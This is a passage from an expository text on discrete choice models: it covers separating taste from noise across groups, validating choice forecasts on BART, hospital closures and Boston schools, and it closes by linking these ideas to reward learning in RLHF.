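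Scales can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the attribute. Punctuality, which nobody recorded, may vary more in one country, or the translated survey may be harder to understand. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Williams, 2009) describes simulations by Hoetker in which ordinary tests falsely indicated a difference in taste in 681 of 1,000 cases when scale differed by 40 per cent.

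Some comparisons are safe even when scales differ. A scale is always positive, so it can't turn a liking into a dislike. It also cancels out of willingness to pay, as section 2 showed, so it can't explain why commuters in one country would pay more to save a minute than those in the other.

### Assuming that some weights are equal

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) illustrates the problem with the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists at American universities. The outcome was whether an assistant professor was promoted in a given year. Departments make this decision, but the mathematics is the same as for a person's choice between two options.

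| Estimated weight on | Men | Women | Women's as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years as assistant professor | 1.909 | 1.408 | 74% |
| Years squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 67% |
| Selectivity of first college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 26% |
| Number of articles | 0.074 | 0.034 | 46% |
| Prestige of department | −0.431 | −0.371 | 86% |

Each article seems to raise the odds of promotion by about 8 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, a difference that is significant on an ordinary test. But all five weights are smaller for women, as we would expect if unrecorded influences varied more among women. Allison cites evidence that women's careers in this period were more varied than men's.

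His solution is to assume that at least one true weight is the same in both groups. The ratio of its two estimates then gives the ratio of the scales, which the analyst can use to convert the other weights. If commuters in both countries care equally about seats, the estimates of 1.0 and 0.7 mean that the second country's scale is 1.43 times the first's. An estimate of 0.35 for any other attribute in the second country then becomes 0.5 in the first country's units.

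Allison first fitted a model in which the five true weights are the same for men and women and only the scale differs. In that model, the estimated scale for women is 1.35 times the scale for men. Letting every weight differ did not improve the fit enough to reject equal weights (chi-square 7.10 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.13). When he let only the weight on articles differ, along with the scale, the difference in that weight between men and women was no longer significant.

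If the overall test had rejected equal weights, at least one true weight would have to differ between men and women, because a change of scale multiplies all of them by the same factor. The lack of a rejection is much weaker evidence. Allison admits that his method would probably find no difference in a sample of any size if every true weight were 40 per cent lower for women. The test for articles alone needs a stronger assumption, that the other four weights are equal, and Allison says there is no foolproof way to choose from the data which weights to hold equal.

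### Taste mistaken for noise

Williams places Allison's model within a larger family, heterogeneous choice models, which have a separate equation for the scale:

σ = exp(γz)

The variable z can be sex, income or anything else that might make the unobserved component more variable. In the biochemist data, z is 1 for women and 0 for men, and γ is 0.302, which gives the same ratio of 1.35.

Williams simulated two groups of 500 people to see how Allison's tests perform when groups have equal scales but different tastes. In one group, the weights on two attributes, x₁ and x₂, were both 1. In the other, the weight on x₂ was always 2, and Williams varied the weight on x₁.

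| True weight on x₁ in the second group | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that wrongly found unequal scales | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that correctly found unequal weights | 99.9% | 91% | 5% | 60% |
| Estimated difference in the weight on x₂ (truly 1) | 3.35 | 1.06 | 0.01 | −0.33 |

The test for unequal scales fails because it assumes that the groups' weights are equal, so it treats a stronger response in one group as a difference in scale even when the weights differ. If the second group cares twice as much about both attributes, the model estimates that this group has half as much noise. A test of equal weights at the usual level then rejects equality in only 5 per cent of runs, the rate expected if the weights were equal.

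The bottom row follows because the model holds the weight on x₁ equal across the groups, and so divides the second group's weights by its true weight on x₁. If that true weight is 3, the second group's weight of 2 on x₂ becomes 0.67. This is 0.33 lower than the first group's weight of 1, although the second group cares twice as much about x₂. The estimate is about right only when the weight on x₁ is 1 in both groups, as the model assumes.

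For the biochemists, the conclusion depends on the order of the tests. Allison allowed for unequal scales first and then found no significant difference in the reward for articles. Williams points out that if the analyst tests the reward for articles first, that difference is significant and the difference in scale is not. In Allison's article, a model in which only the scale differs has a log-likelihood of −836.3, and one in which only the reward for articles differs has a log-likelihood of −835.7, with the same number of parameters. The data slightly favour unequal rewards for publishing, but the gap is far too small to settle a question about discrimination.

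An equation for the scale can include variables besides group membership. When Williams let a computer choose the variables, it selected only the number of articles, perhaps because departments deny promotion to nearly everyone with few articles, while their decisions about people with many articles depend on other things. But in simulations by Keele and Park that Williams describes, leaving a relevant variable out of the scale equation biased the weights more than ignoring unequal scales altogether.

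More detailed answers can make groups easier to compare. Williams uses an American survey that asked whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her child as a mother who stays at home, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If men and women draw the boundaries between these answers at the same points, the group with more varied unrecorded attitudes will give more answers at both ends. The analyst can then estimate each group's scale without assuming that any weight is equal across groups. The survey showed less unexplained variation among men than among women, and less in 1989 than in 1977. But two groups may use the same words differently, and Williams cites evidence that people in equally good health set different thresholds when they rate their health.

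Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, agrees that a difference in scale can't be identified with a single attribute, but is more optimistic when there are several. He suggests testing which weights differ between the groups, treating one that shows no significant difference as equal, and then estimating the scales. However, the test applies to estimated weights, which already include the scale. If commuters in the second country cared 1.43 times as much about punctuality, their estimated weight on it would match the first country's. A researcher following Tutz's procedure could then choose punctuality as the common attribute and conclude that the scales are equal. Assuming that both groups value an attribute alike therefore requires a reason from outside the data.

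### Testing whether the weights are proportional

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere had already proposed a test for comparing samples. For a logit model with K weights, it works as follows.

1. The analyst fits a separate model to each sample and adds the two log-likelihoods.
2. She pools the samples and fits one set of weights, but multiplies all the attributes in the second sample by a common factor. She keeps the factor that gives the highest log-likelihood.
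3. She doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods and compares it with a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If it is too large, the two sets of weights are not proportional and she stops.
4. If the weights pass, she sets the factor to 1 and tests whether the fit becomes significantly worse. If it does, she concludes that the scales differ.

Suppose the estimated weights on time and cost are −1.0 and −2.0 in one country. Estimates of −0.7 and −1.4 in the other would be proportional to these, with a factor of 0.7. If the second country's estimates were −0.7 and −2.0 instead, the test would reject proportionality at step 3 in large enough samples, because commuters there trade time against money differently.

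The trade-off can differ between countries even when tastes are the same. If slow trains are more crowded in one country and the data omit crowding, the weights may differ for that reason, and the test would not identify the cause.

Passing step 3 does not resolve the original ambiguity. The weights would be proportional if the countries had the same tastes but different noise, or if they had the same noise but commuters in one country cared less about everything. Step 4 therefore tests for unequal scales only if the analyst assumes that proportional weights mean equal tastes. Even if the estimates are identical, one country could have both stronger tastes and more noise. Allison's overall test of the biochemists is in effect step 3, and Williams's simulations show what can go wrong with both.

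*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* describes the same procedure for mixed logit, where the test also requires the spread of tastes to match. Two countries can therefore fail the test even if their average weights are the same.

### Two countries, one implant

*Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* (Browne, Manenzhe and colleagues, 2023) applied the Swait–Louviere test to the choices of 800 young women, half in Tshwane, South Africa, and half in Harare, Zimbabwe. Each woman chose nine times between two hypothetical HIV-prevention implants. The implants differed in length, flexibility, duration of protection, number of rods and insertion sites, and whether they dissolved.

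The test rejected proportional weights (chi-square 44.47), so Browne and colleagues did not test the scales and modelled the countries separately. They compared attributes within each country, which cancels the scale. Women in both places cared most about duration. The number of rods and insertion sites mattered half as much as duration in Harare but had no detectable effect in Tshwane. When the interviewers later asked the women to rank the attributes, 23 per cent in Harare and 10 per cent in Tshwane put insertion sites first. These rankings agree with the model and do not depend on a logit scale.

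The different trade-offs are therefore unlikely to come from noise alone, but they may not reflect nationality either. In Tshwane, 74 per cent of the women had finished high school and 10 per cent earned an income, compared with 36 per cent and 40 per cent in Harare. The researchers also set quotas for groups such as women who had never given birth, and recruited through different clinics and organisations. The results describe two samples of women whom developers might want to reach, rather than the average tastes of two countries.

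Differences in survey design can also prevent a comparison. In *Patient preferences for heart valve disease intervention*, the weight on a valve that lasts 20 years was 0.972 for Australian patients and 0.372 for Japanese patients. This does not mean that Australians care 2.6 times as much about durability, because the surveys used different costs and coded some attributes differently. For the same reason, the researchers did not pool the data and instead compared the relative importance of the attributes.

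### Scots, Swedes and medical records

The choice of common attribute is easier to examine when a survey asks nearly the same questions in two countries. Tully, Bernsten and colleagues (2020), in *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, asked 1,004 people in Scotland and 974 in Sweden about research that links anonymous medical records with other data. In each of six questions, people chose one of two projects or rejected both. The projects differed in their purpose, the data they linked, who did the research, who oversaw it and who kept any profit.

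Logit models fitted separately to each country gave larger weights in Scotland for 11 of the 14 attribute levels, as if Scots had stronger views about almost everything. Tully and colleagues then assumed that people in both countries cared equally about the purpose of the research. Under that assumption, Scottish weights were 1.27 times larger because Scottish choices were less noisy. After adjusting for this, they found significant differences only for oversight.

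The result depends on assuming that the purpose attribute has the same weights in both countries. The table converts the Scottish weights into Swedish units in two ways. The first makes this assumption, as Tully and colleagues did, and the second instead assumes equal weights on oversight by the relevant public service. Each weight measures how much people prefer a level to the least attractive level of the same attribute.

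| | Sweden | Scotland, as estimated | Scotland, if purpose has equal weight | Scotland, if public-service oversight has equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research for general public benefit | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Only health records linked | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.58 |
| Profit goes to public services | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.27 |
| Oversight by public service | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
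| Oversight by government | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Two accounts of how Scots and Swedes differ predict exactly the same choices. If we assume that both groups give purpose equal weight, Scots care about as much as Swedes about which data researchers link, and less about oversight. If we instead assume that both give public-service oversight equal weight, Scots care more than twice as much as Swedes about the data, but their choices contain 72 per cent more noise.

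The first version is simpler because most of its Scottish weights match the Swedish ones. Tully and colleagues chose the purpose attribute because its weights did not differ significantly between the countries in an ordinary logit model, although they mark the difference for general public benefit as significant in their table. As with Tutz's procedure, even similar estimates would not prove that tastes are equal.

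In both versions, oversight matters less to Scots relative to the other attributes. Oversight by the relevant public service was worth slightly more than general public benefit to Swedes, but only about half as much to Scots. Noise can't explain that difference, but it might come from the survey, because the relevant public service was the National Health Service in the Scottish survey and the county council in the Swedish one. People may have been judging different institutions rather than valuing oversight differently.

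Before the choices began, the survey also excluded 461 people in Scotland and 513 in Sweden who said that data linkage should never be permitted, about a third of those who started in each country. People in the two countries tended to object at different questions. For example, 104 of those excluded in Scotland and 186 in Sweden objected at the question about who the researchers were. The samples also differed in age, with 37 per cent of the Scottish sample aged 55 or over, compared with 21 per cent of the Swedish one. The estimates therefore cover only people who accept data linkage in principle, and some of the differences between the countries may come from age.

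### Comparing probabilities instead of weights

An analyst who wants to know how choices differ, rather than why, can compare predicted probabilities, as *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (2009) recommends. A probability depends only on the estimated weights, so the analyst doesn't need to separate taste from noise. Allison's estimates imply the following chances of promotion for female and male biochemists in their sixth year who attended an undergraduate college of medium selectivity (4 on a scale of 1 to 7) and work in a department of medium prestige (2.5 on a scale of 0.65 to 4.6).

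| Articles published | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| Women | 18% | 23% | 30% |

Going from 10 articles to 20 raises a man's chance by 17 points and a woman's by 7. These numbers would be the same whether departments gave women less credit for articles or unrecorded influences varied more among women. Allison's example omits many variables from the original study, and he warned against drawing substantive conclusions from it. With a complete model, though, a woman deciding whether to write another ten articles would find these probabilities more useful than the underlying weights.

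Average partial effects allow the same kind of comparison, averaged over each group. They show whether a change in an attribute moves more choices in one group than in another. They do not show which group cares more about the attribute, because the effect also depends on how many people are close to undecided. If an attribute of the bus has a weight of 1, a small improvement in it raises the bus's share at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit in a town where half of the residents take the bus, and 9 points in a town where a tenth do. The effect would also be 9 points in a town where half take the bus but the weight is only 0.36.

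Predicting both groups' choices for options with the same attributes removes differences caused by, for example, faster buses in one town, but not differences in the general appeal of the bus. The biochemists are an easier case because men and women with no articles have almost the same chance of promotion, so the different gains from publishing don't come from different starting points.

### When the baseline decides the answer

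Political scientists often use choice experiments, which they call conjoint experiments, to compare groups of voters. They usually report how much an attribute level raises the share of people who choose an option, compared with a baseline level of the same attribute. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that the choice of baseline can determine the sign, size and significance of the difference between two groups.

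Suppose a survey presents election candidates who are teachers, lawyers or farmers, and each group chooses them at these rates:

| | Teacher | Lawyer | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger voters | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Older voters | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Whether younger voters seem to like lawyers more or less than older voters do depends on the baseline occupation, even though both groups choose lawyers equally often. With teachers as the baseline, being a lawyer adds 10 points among younger voters and nothing among older ones. With farmers as the baseline, it subtracts 10 points among younger voters and still makes no difference among older ones. The comparison reverses because the zero of utility is arbitrary (section 2). The choices show how each group compares lawyers with teachers, but not how much each likes lawyers in absolute terms.

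Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting the percentages in the table, called marginal means, and using a single test of whether the groups differ on any level of the attribute. The comparison then no longer depends on the baseline, but marginal means still mix taste with noise. For example, older voters may not care what a candidate does for a living, or they may have clicked through the survey without reading it.

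### Does asking twice measure the noise?

Repeating a question may show how noisy a group's answers are. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) replicated eight published conjoint studies and found that people given the same choice twice within a short time picked the same option only about 75 per cent of the time.

Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability τ. If errors are independent and equally likely in every question, a person's two answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − τ)² + τ². An agreement rate of 75 per cent therefore means that τ is about 15 per cent. Errors in both directions partly cancel, so a true difference of 20 points between two attribute levels shrinks to 14. In a group with an agreement rate of 65 per cent, the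 same difference shrinks to 11 points. Without a correction, the less consistent group would seem to care less about the attribute. Clayton and colleagues report that correcting the error often strengthens a study's results but sometimes weakens or reverses them, and that their method also works within subgroups.

The correction is useful if people have fixed preferences and sometimes click on the wrong candidate. It does not solve the problem of scale in a random-utility model, where a changed answer can reflect a new draw of ε. In a logit model with fresh draws, someone with a utility gap of 1 and a scale of 1 gives the same answer twice 61 per cent of the time. Agreement drops to 53 per cent if either the gap falls to 0.5 or the scale doubles, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish people who care less from people whose choices are noisier.

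### One year of health in two countries

Health economists avoid the logit unit by setting the value of full health to 1 and the value of death to 0. States that people consider worse than death have negative values. A widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, describes health with five levels on each of five dimensions, such as pain and mobility, which makes 3,125 possible states. Countries use their own surveys to assign values to these states.

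*Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries* compared value sets from six countries. For the median state, the highest and lowest values differed by 0.26. The gap was largest for severe problems on all five dimensions, valued at 0.353 in Uruguay and −0.289 in the Netherlands. Restoring a person in this state to full health for a year would therefore count as a gain of 0.65 with the Uruguayan values and 1.29 with the Dutch ones. With the same clinical trial results, a treatment could look about twice as effective for its price under the Dutch values.

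Agreement seems much closer in *Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model*, which estimated values for 400 health states from choices made in Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United States. Each country's values had a correlation of about 0.99 or more with the pooled values. These correlations show that the countries agree on which states are worse and on the relative distances between them. They do not show whether the countries agree on how bad the states are compared with death, because a correlation stays the same when all of one country's values rise by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive number. For example, if every state were twice as far from full health in one country as in another, the correlation would be perfect, but treatments would count for twice as much in the first country.

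Values also depend on whom researchers ask and about what. According to *International comparison of experience-based health state values at the population level*, people who had trouble with their usual activities rated their own health much lower in every country studied. Most value sets based on imagined states give usual activities much less importance. If one country asked patients about their own health and another asked the public to imagine being ill, a gap between their values could therefore come from the difference in method.

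### Equal noise and equal utility

If a researcher could justify assuming that the unobserved component has the same scale in both countries, she could compare weights between them. A larger weight would mean that an attribute matters more relative to the unobserved component. The assumption would still not imply that a unit of utility is worth the same to two people.

As section 2 showed, multiplying all of a person's utilities, including the random part, by the same positive number never changes her choices. So one commuter could care ten times as much as another about everything that affects her journey and still make the same choices. Setting the noise equal for both commuters is therefore a decision about how to compare them, and their choices cannot confirm or contradict it.

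Comparisons between people can change with the unit used to measure utility. Suppose a city can keep only one of two early trains, and two commuters each need a different one. Losing her train would lower the first commuter's utility by 2 units and the second's by 1, with each measured in units of her own noise. But the first would pay only 3 dollars a day to keep her train, while the second would pay 6. The first commuter's loss is therefore larger in noise units but smaller in dollars. The rankings may differ because the second commuter is richer, or because the first has fewer unrecorded reasons to change her mind from day to day.

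One could instead give every person's best possible journey a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0. A commuter who hardly minds how she travels would then count as much as one for whom a bad journey means hours of pain. Health economists make a similar choice when they treat the difference in value between death and full health as the same for everyone. The moral argument for this is that it counts each person's year of full health equally, whatever her income. But people's choices between treatments can't show that the difference really is equal.

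## How well do recovered utilities predict choices they were not fitted to?

An analyst can check whether her estimated utility weights predict choices that she did not use to estimate them. The easiest way is to set aside part of the data and predict it. This gives little evidence of how well the weights would predict choices after a new railway opens or a hospital closes, because the choices she set aside were made from the same options as the rest. In a harder test, she fits the model to choices made before the options change and compares its predictions with what people do afterwards.

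### The BART forecast

The best-known test of this kind concerns Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco that opened in stages between 1972 and 1974. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before it was running, fitted logit models to their journeys by car and bus, and surveyed them again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of journeys to work. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) reports that the team forecast 6.3 per cent and that the actual share was 6.2 per cent.

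The detailed results are less favorable. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, fitted a logit model to the choices of 771 workers before BART opened and used it to predict how a later sample would travel. The first two numerical columns show the results with every option included. For the last two, Train removed the four people who walked to a BART station and deleted walking to BART from everyone else's choice set.

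| Journey to work (%) | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all options included, the model predicted that BART would carry 12.3 per cent of journeys, nearly twice the actual 6.8 per cent and not far below the official forecast. The well-known figures of 6.3 and 6.2 per cent come from the second comparison, which leaves out one option, and McFadden's figures for the other modes also match that comparison. Removing an option is a reasonable way to locate the error, but nobody could have known before BART opened which option to remove.

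Even in the second comparison, the model underestimates driving alone by 4 percentage points and overestimates bus travel by nearly 3. The match for BART was also partly luck. The actual shares imply a sample of 635 workers, of whom 39 reached BART by bus or car, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around BART's 6.2 per cent share runs from about 4.3 to 8.1 per cent.

Train considered one possible cause of the errors, independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property makes a logit model predict that too many people will switch from cars when a new kind of public transport resembles an existing one. The logit model had overestimated the total share of public transport by 37 per cent. Two models in which travellers first choose between car, carpool and public transport, and then between kinds of public transport, overestimated it by 35 and 22 per cent. The property may therefore explain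 some of the error, but most of it remained in both models.

A bigger problem was that the team had no data on how people felt about BART, so Train had to assume that the unrecorded features of walking to a BART station were, taken together, as attractive as those of walking to a bus stop. When he fitted the same model to choices made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was significantly below zero, so something unrecorded was putting people off. He found no significant sign that people valued the recorded attributes, such as waiting time, differently for trains and buses.

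Some of the data were also wrong, and McFadden writes that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons". The walking times to bus stops came from a computer model of the network planned for 1980, and nobody had lengthened them to allow for bus lines that did not yet exist. The average walk to the bus in the earlier sample was 1.78 times as long as in the later one, although bus services had hardly changed. Understated walking times would make the model predict too many bus passengers, which it did.

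### When a hospital closes

Removing an option should be easier to forecast than adding one, because people's past choices already provide evidence about the options that remain. American competition authorities need such forecasts when two hospitals want to merge. They estimate the diversion ratio, which is the share of one hospital's patients who would go to the other if the first were unavailable. If it is high, the merged hospitals can demand higher prices, because an insurer that refuses to pay them would leave many patients with neither their first nor their second choice.

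In *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) studied six hospitals that closed suddenly after an earthquake near Los Angeles, tornadoes in Georgia and Oklahoma, and Superstorm Sandy in New York. They fitted eight models to admissions before each disaster and used them to predict 94 diversion ratios. The simplest model gave every patient in the area the same utilities. Most of the others included travel time, a constant for each hospital, or both, and several let the weights depend on patient characteristics such as age and diagnosis. The most flexible model sorted patients into small groups by zip code, severity of illness, age and type of diagnosis, and used each hospital's share of admissions within each group.

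All eight models underestimated the large diversion ratios. When a hospital took 20 per cent of the closed hospital's patients, the most flexible model's prediction was about 5 percentage points too low on average. Among patients who needed urgent care or were giving birth, the shortfall grew by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in actual diversion in models with both travel time and hospital constants, and by about 6 points in models that lacked one of them.

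Part of this pattern would appear in any imperfect forecast. The hospitals that took the most patients will include many that took more than anyone could have expected, so forecasts for them will usually be too low. Sorting the errors by distance avoids this problem because distances are known in advance. The most flexible model's predictions were on average 1.2 points too low for hospitals closer than average and 7.4 points too high for the small or distant hospitals that Raval and colleagues had combined into a single option. The models therefore make a systematic mistake about how far people will travel.

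One likely reason is that the closed hospital's patients disliked travelling more than other patients with the same recorded characteristics. To test this, Raval and colleagues let the weight on travel time vary between patients, as in mixed logit. This reduced the tendency to underestimate large ratios by 20 to 25 per cent. However, they chose the amount of variation by checking which value best predicted diversion after the closures. In one version they chose it using only the other disasters, which is fairer, but an analyst with only pre-closure data would not have known the right value.

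The most flexible model was the best at predicting which hospital each patient would choose, but it predicted diversion ratios no better than a model with only travel time and a constant for each hospital. An analyst who selects a model because it predicts individual choices well may therefore gain nothing when she uses it to assess a merger.

One of the largest errors arose because Hurricane Sandy changed who was treating patients as well as which hospitals were open. After the storm closed NYU Langone, a leading teaching hospital, the most flexible model predicted that 7 per cent of NYU's patients would go to Lenox Hill Hospital, but 20 per cent did. Lenox Hill had welcomed NYU's doctors, and 45 per cent of the patients those doctors admitted after the storm went there.

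Referrals can make the models' predictions wrong even when no doctor moves. In an example from Raval and colleagues, half of an area's patients see a doctor who sends 40 per cent of them to a hospital that later closes and 30 per cent each to hospitals A and B. The other half see a doctor who sends 60 per cent to the closing hospital, 40 per cent to B and nobody to A. Overall, A gets 15 per cent of patients and B gets 35 per cent, so a logit model that ignores doctors predicts that A will take 30 per cent of the closed hospital's patients. A will take only 20 per cent, because most of those patients see the doctor who sends nobody to A.

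### Boston's schools

Raval and colleagues ran their models after the closures, and Train removed an option after seeing how people had travelled. When researchers already know the outcome, they may unintentionally favour the models that fit it. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, guarded against this by publishing forecasts before Boston changed its school choice system in 2014.

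Families in Boston rank the schools they are allowed to apply to, and a computer assigns places so that nobody gains by misstating their preferences. A reform changed which schools each family could rank. The average applicant for K1, the first of the two main kindergarten years, kept nine options, lost sixteen and gained three. Pathak and Shi fitted logit and mixed logit models to earlier rankings. They published the mixed logit specification before the reform, but the model took too long to estimate by then. The attributes included walking distance, test scores, the school's ethnic mix and whether a sibling went there.

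They compared both models with a simple rule that needed no data on past choices. Under this rule, families put a child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then a language programme if the child is still learning English. After that, they prefer schools that the city puts in a higher tier for test results, and the nearest school within each tier. The models and the rule predicted children's chances of getting into a high-tier school, how far they would travel and how many children would be left without a place in each of 14 neighbourhoods.

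For K1, the logit models were more accurate than the rule. For K2, the next grade, the rule did slightly better on two of the three outcomes, mainly because Pathak and Shi also had to forecast who would apply. More children than they expected moved up from K1, fewer new children applied, and a new language test reduced the number who qualified for English-learner programmes. When they repeated the forecasts using the actual applicants, the logit models did better for both grades. In the original K2 forecast, the rule's errors about choices happened to offset the errors about applicants.

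The choices themselves were stable, since refitting the logit models to rankings made after the reform hardly improved their predictions of the three outcomes. The rule predicted that more than half of families would put a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35 per cent did. Mixed logit was no more accurate than plain logit, which Pathak and Shi attribute to their detailed data. They knew the walking distance from every child's home to every school, whereas the hospital data gave only a patient's zip code. This difference may be why varying weights helped more with hospitals.

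A city mainly needs to know which plan is better, and an inaccurate forecast can still get that right. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans, including the old system, on all three outcomes in every neighbourhood. Their benchmark was a logit model fitted to choices made after the reform and applied to the real applicants. The logit model fitted to earlier choices reversed 5 per cent of the comparisons between plans when given the real applicants and 16 per cent when given the forecast ones. The rule reversed nearly a third. This test favours the logit model over the rule, because nobody could observe the outcomes of the plans that Boston rejected and the benchmark was itself a logit model. Still, the rise from 5 to 16 per cent shows that an error about who will apply can matter more than an error about what applicants want.

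### What people say they would pay

The BART team could not have learned from bus and car journeys how people would feel about walking to a BART station. Asking them is often the only way to find out before a new service opens, and McFadden now recommends well-designed hypothetical questions for this. But survey respondents don't have to pay for the options they choose, so their answers may differ from what they would do.

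Researchers measure the effect by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the offer is real. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual value of 1.35. This was well below the factor of two or three that many people had assumed, though some studies found much larger ratios. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which used 462 observations from 87 studies, put the overstatement at a factor of two. The error evidently varies a great deal between surveys, so dividing every stated value by 1.35 would not reliably correct it.

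Even an overstatement by a factor of 1.35 can spoil a forecast. The commuters in section 1 valued a minute at 20 cents, with weights of −0.10 on minutes and −0.50 on dollars. If a survey led them to overstate this value by that factor, they would appear willing to pay 27 cents a minute. With the weight on minutes unchanged, the weight on dollars would be about −0.37. For a train that is ten minutes faster than the bus and four dollars more expensive, these weights would give a predicted share of 38 per cent, when the true share is 27. If the fares were equal, the error would disappear, because the weight on dollars would not affect the prediction.

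Stated choices do not always forecast worse than real ones. *Stated choice for transportation demand management models* tested both at one workplace where commuters had changed how they travelled. Predictions from stated choices came within 1 per cent of the actual switching, while a method that worked backwards from real choices came within 10 per cent. With only one site, the close agreement may be partly due to chance, as it was for BART.

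### Good forecasts from wrong utilities

A model that passes these tests can predict choice frequencies under conditions like those of the test, but its utilities may still be wrong. A logit model fitted to the choices of the cyclist in section 2 ranks her two options in the wrong order, yet it correctly predicts that she will cycle on 60 per cent of mornings next month, and further forecasts of this kind would not reveal the mistake, however many were correct.

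Testing a model on new choice sets does not always reveal that it is wrong. Fishburn's speed town and privacy town have the same shares in every choice set, so a model that describes the wrong town would pass every test based on those shares.

A model can even predict choices well without containing utilities. Raval and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, report that machine-learning methods predicted patients' choices better than traditional models, although this advantage shrank when disasters closed hospitals. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that a method has recovered what people value.

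Wrong weights are especially hard to detect when a missing attribute is correlated with a recorded one. Pathak and Shi point out that families who seem to prefer schools with many white and Asian pupils may care about reputation, safety or special programmes that tend to go with them. They didn't need to know which to make their forecasts, because the reform changed which schools families could choose from but left the schools almost unchanged. A school's recorded attributes were therefore still correlated with the same unrecorded ones.

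Suppose families choose between two equally distant schools, and their systematic utility is 0.2 × test score + 0.8 × safety, with both attributes measured in points. Nobody has recorded safety, but among existing schools, one that scores a point higher on tests is always a point safer too. A logit model will give test scores a weight of 1.0, five times the true weight.

| Change | Lead in test score | Lead in safety | Predicted share | Actual share |
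|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families may now choose an existing school that was previously closed to them | 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Tutoring raises the scores of one of two equal schools | 2 | 0 | 88% | 60% |

The forecast for the new choice set is exactly right, and it would stay right for any number of existing schools. A city that used the same weights to predict the effect of tutoring would expect the school's share to rise from 50 per cent to 88, but it would rise only to 60. Tutoring raises scores without making the school safer, and the model's weight on scores included the value of safety.

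BART broke a link between a recorded attribute and unrecorded ones. In the earlier data, walking to public transport always meant walking to a bus stop, and BART stations differed from bus stops in ways the data did not record. Predicting more bus journeys correctly would not have revealed this. Likewise, a model's success after a change in choice sets is not enough to show that it can predict how tutoring will affect demand for schools. A city could test that by tutoring pupils at a few schools picked by lottery and checking whether the model predicts how many more families apply to them.

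## What follows for learning rewards from human behaviour?

Developers of AI systems also infer utilities from choices, but they call these utilities rewards. A reward is a number that a developer trains an AI system to make as large as possible. Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is or how well an egg is scrambled, so developers ask people to choose between examples, or watch what people do, and infer the reward from that behaviour.

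Wrong weights do more harm in a learned reward than in a forecast of school applications. The school model in the last section gave test scores five times their true weight, but it still predicted correctly as long as high scores and safety went together. Training pushes an AI system towards whatever raises its reward. If the reward gives one attribute too much weight, the system will tend to produce more of that attribute without the others that used to come with it, just as a school might raise its scores by tutoring pupils for the test without becoming any safer.

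### Comparing two responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, usually a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number r. The standard assumption is

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It is the logit model of section 1 with two options and r in place of V. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives it the same way, from extreme-value draws. The network replaces the list of recorded attributes, since it has to learn which features of the text matter.

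As in section 2, the zero of utility is arbitrary. Here each prompt has its own zero, so comparisons can't show whether the responses to a prompt are all good or all bad.

### Choices with future consequences

A commuter who buys a monthly pass is thinking of later journeys, so her choice today doesn't show how much she enjoys paying for passes. In 1987 the economist John Rust extended McFadden's logit model to such decisions. At each step a person is in some state s and takes an action a, which yields a reward r(s, a) and leads to a new state. Her choices follow from three equations:

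Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (expected W of the next state)

W(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q is the systematic utility of an action, including its consequences. W is the utility she can expect from being in a state and choosing well there. The discount factor, δ, measures how much the next step counts compared with the current one. If δ is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary logit model.

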